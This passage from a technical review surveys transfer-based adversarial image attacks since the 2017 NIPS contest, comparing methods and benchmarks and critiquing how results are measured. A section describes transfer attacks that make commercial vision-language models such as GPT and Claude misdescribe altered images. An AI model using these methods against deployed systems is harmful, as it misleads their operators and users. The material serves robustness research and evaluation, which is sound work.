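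To test input diversity, Xie and colleagues repeated the contest's final-round procedure with the Tsinghua team's eight surrogates. They report an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for momentum alone. However, three of the six targets in that average were public networks that the attack had used as surrogates. Against the three competition defences alone, adding input diversity raised the average from 35.7% to 51.4%. The published average therefore overstates the attack's success against unfamiliar defences and understates how much input diversity helped.

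Xie and colleagues also report the official competition results of the Tsinghua team's attack against these defences. The attack fooled the guided denoiser on 13.6% of the images, equal to its worst-case score over all defences, so the team's own defence was apparently the one that best resisted it.

The translation-invariant method, from Dong and colleagues, optimises the perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 225 copies, which would normally require 225 gradients per step. But a network responds almost identically to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so the program computes only one gradient. It then shifts this gradient 225 ways and takes a weighted average, which amounts to blurring it.

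If three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +4, −1 and +3, a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the middle value to 1 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so the attack raises the middle pixel instead of lowering it. Sharma's team had already smoothed gradients without knowing why it worked so well. Dong and colleagues suggest that defended networks base their answers on different regions of the picture than ordinary networks do. A perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network's regions therefore misses the regions a defended network uses, whereas a smoother one depends less on exact positions.

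Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, made two changes. Their attack first moves the image a little in the direction of the accumulated momentum and computes the gradient there, an idea Yurii Nesterov introduced for general optimisation in 1983. It also averages the gradients of five copies of the image, with colour values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They justify the copies by showing that multiplying the colour values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3 hardly changes the loss of four networks. The darkest copy, at 1/16 or about 0.06, falls outside that range.

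These changes affect different parts of the calculation, so an attacker can use them all at once. With *T* for random resizing and padding and *W* for the blur, the combined attack replaces the gradient in the momentum method by

$$G_t = W * \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x J\Big(T\big(\tfrac{1}{2^i}\,(x_t + \alpha\mu g_t)\big),\, y\Big), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}$$

The table shows how often each version fooled the three defences.

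| Tested by | Attack | Guided denoiser | Random resizing and padding | NIPS-r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | momentum | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | with input diversity | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | momentum | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | with input diversity | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | with input diversity and translation invariance | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
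| Lin and colleagues | momentum | 36.9% | 29.3% | 40.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | with input diversity and translation invariance | 84.8% | 75.3% | 80.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | with all the changes | 96.1% | 91.3% | 94.4% |

Only rows from the same paper are directly comparable. Dong's and Lin's groups always used the maximum ε of 16 and computed their attacks on four ordinary networks. Xie's group drew ε from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and computed its attacks on a set of networks that included Tramèr's. These differences probably explain why its plain momentum attack did better than the other groups' against random resizing and padding, a defence built on Tramèr's network, but worse against the denoiser.

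By August 2019, the contest's three best defences labelled only 4% to 9% of the images correctly under the strongest of these attacks, whose developers had used no information about the defences. Athalye and Carlini had already broken the method behind the denoiser, using full access to it. The later results undermine the remaining claim made for the defences, that they protect against attackers without access.

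### Comparing attacks under equal conditions

Each group chose its own surrogates and images, so the original papers are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used the 1,000 DEV images, an ε of 16 and, for most attacks, a single surrogate, ResNet-50. Non-targeted attacks took ten steps. The targets included seven other ordinary networks and five defences. Four of the networks were transformers, a newer type that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Only one of the defences, the guided denoiser, came from the 2017 contest.

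The table gives the success rates of some non-targeted attacks. The second column is the average of the individual results for the seven ordinary networks. DiffPure is a newer defence that uses an image generator to remove the perturbation.

| Attack | Seven ordinary networks | Guided denoiser | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 19.6% | 5.9% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
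| Momentum | 34.3% | 17.9% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Nesterov momentum | 37.6% | 18.2% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| Momentum, translation invariance | 31.1% | 25.4% | 41.7% | 32.3% |
| Momentum, scaled copies | 48.5% | 35.6% | 40.8% | 17.7% |
| Momentum, input diversity | 50.9% | 42.0% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
| OPS, the strongest attack tested | 96.5% | 98.1% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

Nesterov's method improves little on ordinary momentum here, so the scaled copies probably account for most of the improvement Lin's group achieved. Translation invariance makes the attack slightly weaker against ordinary networks but stronger against the defences, as its designers intended. Input diversity, the oldest of the extensions, beats the others on ordinary networks and on the denoiser.

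Wang and colleagues also found that some newer attacks performed no better than older ones. AI-FGTM, which changes how the attack sets its step size and momentum, averaged 36.3% over all the models, compared with 38.3% for the plain momentum attack. They concluded that some earlier papers probably made unfair comparisons, for example by testing a new method against weak alternatives.

Some of the recent progress comes from extra computation. Many newer attacks compute gradients for many copies of an image at every step. The contest had controlled computation by limiting each batch to 500 seconds. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use. They also recommend saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because several papers had tested images with fractional colour values that PNG files cannot store.

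Targeted attacks have also improved since 2017, when success rates for targeted transfer were close to zero in most tests. In the same benchmark, a method called L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply, ran for 300 steps and made the seven other ordinary networks give the chosen label between 41.5% and 93.6% of the time. It succeeded on 86.8% of the images against the guided denoiser, but on only 0.2% against the adversarially trained network.

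An earlier benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (2023), compared 30 transfer attacks on the same images. The best combination of two methods, SIA and the Tsinghua team's technique of averaging the logits of several surrogate models, had a success rate of 78.5%. SIA applies different transformations to different blocks of the image. Much newer ways of combining surrogates did not work better with SIA.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

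New attack papers still follow much the same procedure. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests a non-targeted attack on the DEV images, against targets that include all three of the 2017 defences. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares its method with the momentum and Nesterov attacks, and combines it with input diversity, translation invariance and scaled copies. Its targets include three networks that Tramèr's group produced by ensemble adversarial training. *IDATA* also uses these networks, along with newer defences such as DiffPure.

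Researchers have also used transfer attacks against vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Companies do not release the weights of their commercial models, so attackers craft their images using public surrogate models. A typical attack alters an image so that the model describes a different image chosen by the attacker. Researchers score how well the description matches the chosen image and count the attack as a success if the score reaches a threshold.

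The choice of threshold can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports in its title a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested the same attack, M-Attack, with stricter thresholds. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 22.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. Against the newer GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.1% and 0.2%. The 2026 paper's own attack reached 54.3% on GPT-4o and 17.7% on GPT-5.4 at 0.8.

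At 0.9, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports 3.8% against GPT-5.4 and 12.1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An October paper, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), reports an average of 66.7% over three models of the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the strongest older attack in the same test. Commercial models remain open to transfer attacks, but because the papers score attacks differently, their results can't be compared to tell whether the models are becoming harder to fool.

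This research is linked to the 2017 contest partly by method, since attackers again combine several surrogate models and hope that the result carries over to the target model. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the organisers' report. The October paper uses 1,000 pairs of pictures, which would fit the DEV set, but that number is too common in this field to show where the pictures came from.

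### Problems with the images

Unlike the secret FINAL set, the DEV set has been public since July 2017, so researchers can fit their methods to it. Dong and colleagues, for example, chose the size of their blur by trying eleven sizes against five defences, including the three from the contest, and then reported their main results on the same 1,000 images and the same defences. The exact choice probably mattered little, because success rates levelled off at the size they picked. But a researcher who tries many variants and reports the best will usually overestimate its success rate. If 20 variants all have a true success rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 53% on 1,000 images. In practice the gain is smaller, because all the variants are tested on the same photographs and their errors are partly shared.

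Chance also limits what anyone can conclude from a single result. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* images, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 3.1 percentage points when *p* is 50% and *n* is 1,000. In Wang's benchmark, Nesterov momentum fooled the denoiser on 182 images and ordinary momentum on 179. Even if the Nesterov attack fooled the same 179 images and three more, a coin tossed three times would give such a one-sided result a quarter of the time.

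Papers also differ on where the images came from and which images the name refers to. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the DEV images as coming from ImageNet's 2012 collection, although the organisers say that they used photographs from outside any public dataset. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the name "ImageNet-compatible" for 1,000 images sampled at random from the ImageNet validation distribution. Mixing up the two sets could distort results considerably, because classifiers misclassify ordinary validation photographs much more often than the competition images. An attack on Tramèr's network could appear 18 points stronger on the validation photographs even if it changed no pixels.

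Errors on unaltered images may distort Wang's benchmark too. The adversarially trained network mislabels about 40% of the images under almost every attack in the table, even the basic iterative method, which hardly transfers to anything else. It probably gets many of those images wrong without an attack. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using only photographs that all their networks labelled correctly.

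*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends the same precaution and a lower perturbation limit. The contest used ε values of both 4 and 16, but most of the papers discussed here use only 16, the contest's maximum, which makes attacks easier. At that limit, an attack may succeed partly because it visibly damages the picture. The 2026 paper proposes an ε of 4 for non-targeted attacks but keeps 16 for targeted attacks, because most of them almost never succeed at 4.

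### Are the old defences still worth attacking?

The age of the defences seems a more serious problem than the age of the images. Recht and colleagues found that years of reuse had hardly changed how ImageNet classifiers ranked. *BlackboxBench* tested the attacks on five random subsets of ImageNet's validation photographs, each with one image per label, and reported that such a subset reliably reflects an attack's performance. Neither result comes from the DEV set, but both suggest that a new set of 1,000 photographs would produce a similar ranking.

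New defences could change the ranking much more. Taken alone, L2T's 86.8% success rate against the denoiser suggests that targeted transfer attacks have almost defeated image defences, but the 0.2% against an adversarially trained network suggests the opposite. The denoiser is still useful for measuring transfer because it separates strong attacks from weak ones, with success rates in the table ranging from 6% to 98%. But it is a poor substitute for a defence that someone might use today, especially as its weaknesses have been public since 2018.

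Some researchers now use other images instead of the competition's. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses the 5,000 ImageNet photographs from RobustBench's evaluations and tests each attack on 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet models.

The best argument for keeping the old test is that it makes results comparable across years. Using the same images also makes small differences between attacks easier to detect. Suppose one attack fools 500 of 1,000 images and another fools 520. With two separate sets of images, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points, so the two-point lead would mean little. With the same images, the attacks might have different results on only 100 of them, with the better attack alone fooling 60 and the other alone fooling 40. The margin of error would then be just under 2 points, barely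 smaller than the lead. Readers can check this only if the researchers publish their results for each image.

Published numbers may not be comparable even when papers use the same images and defences. The plain momentum attack succeeds against the guided denoiser 14.9% of the time in Xie's paper, 38.6% in Dong's, 36.9% in Lin's and 17.9% in Wang's. The papers used different surrogates and values of ε, and sometimes different photographs. Wang and colleagues also point out that the standard software library now supplies updated, more robust weights for the ResNet networks, so two groups that both attack "ResNet-50" may be attacking different models. Comparisons across years are only reliable when someone reruns the old and new attacks under the same conditions, as Wang's group did. The fixed set of images and the surviving code from 2017 are still useful for this.
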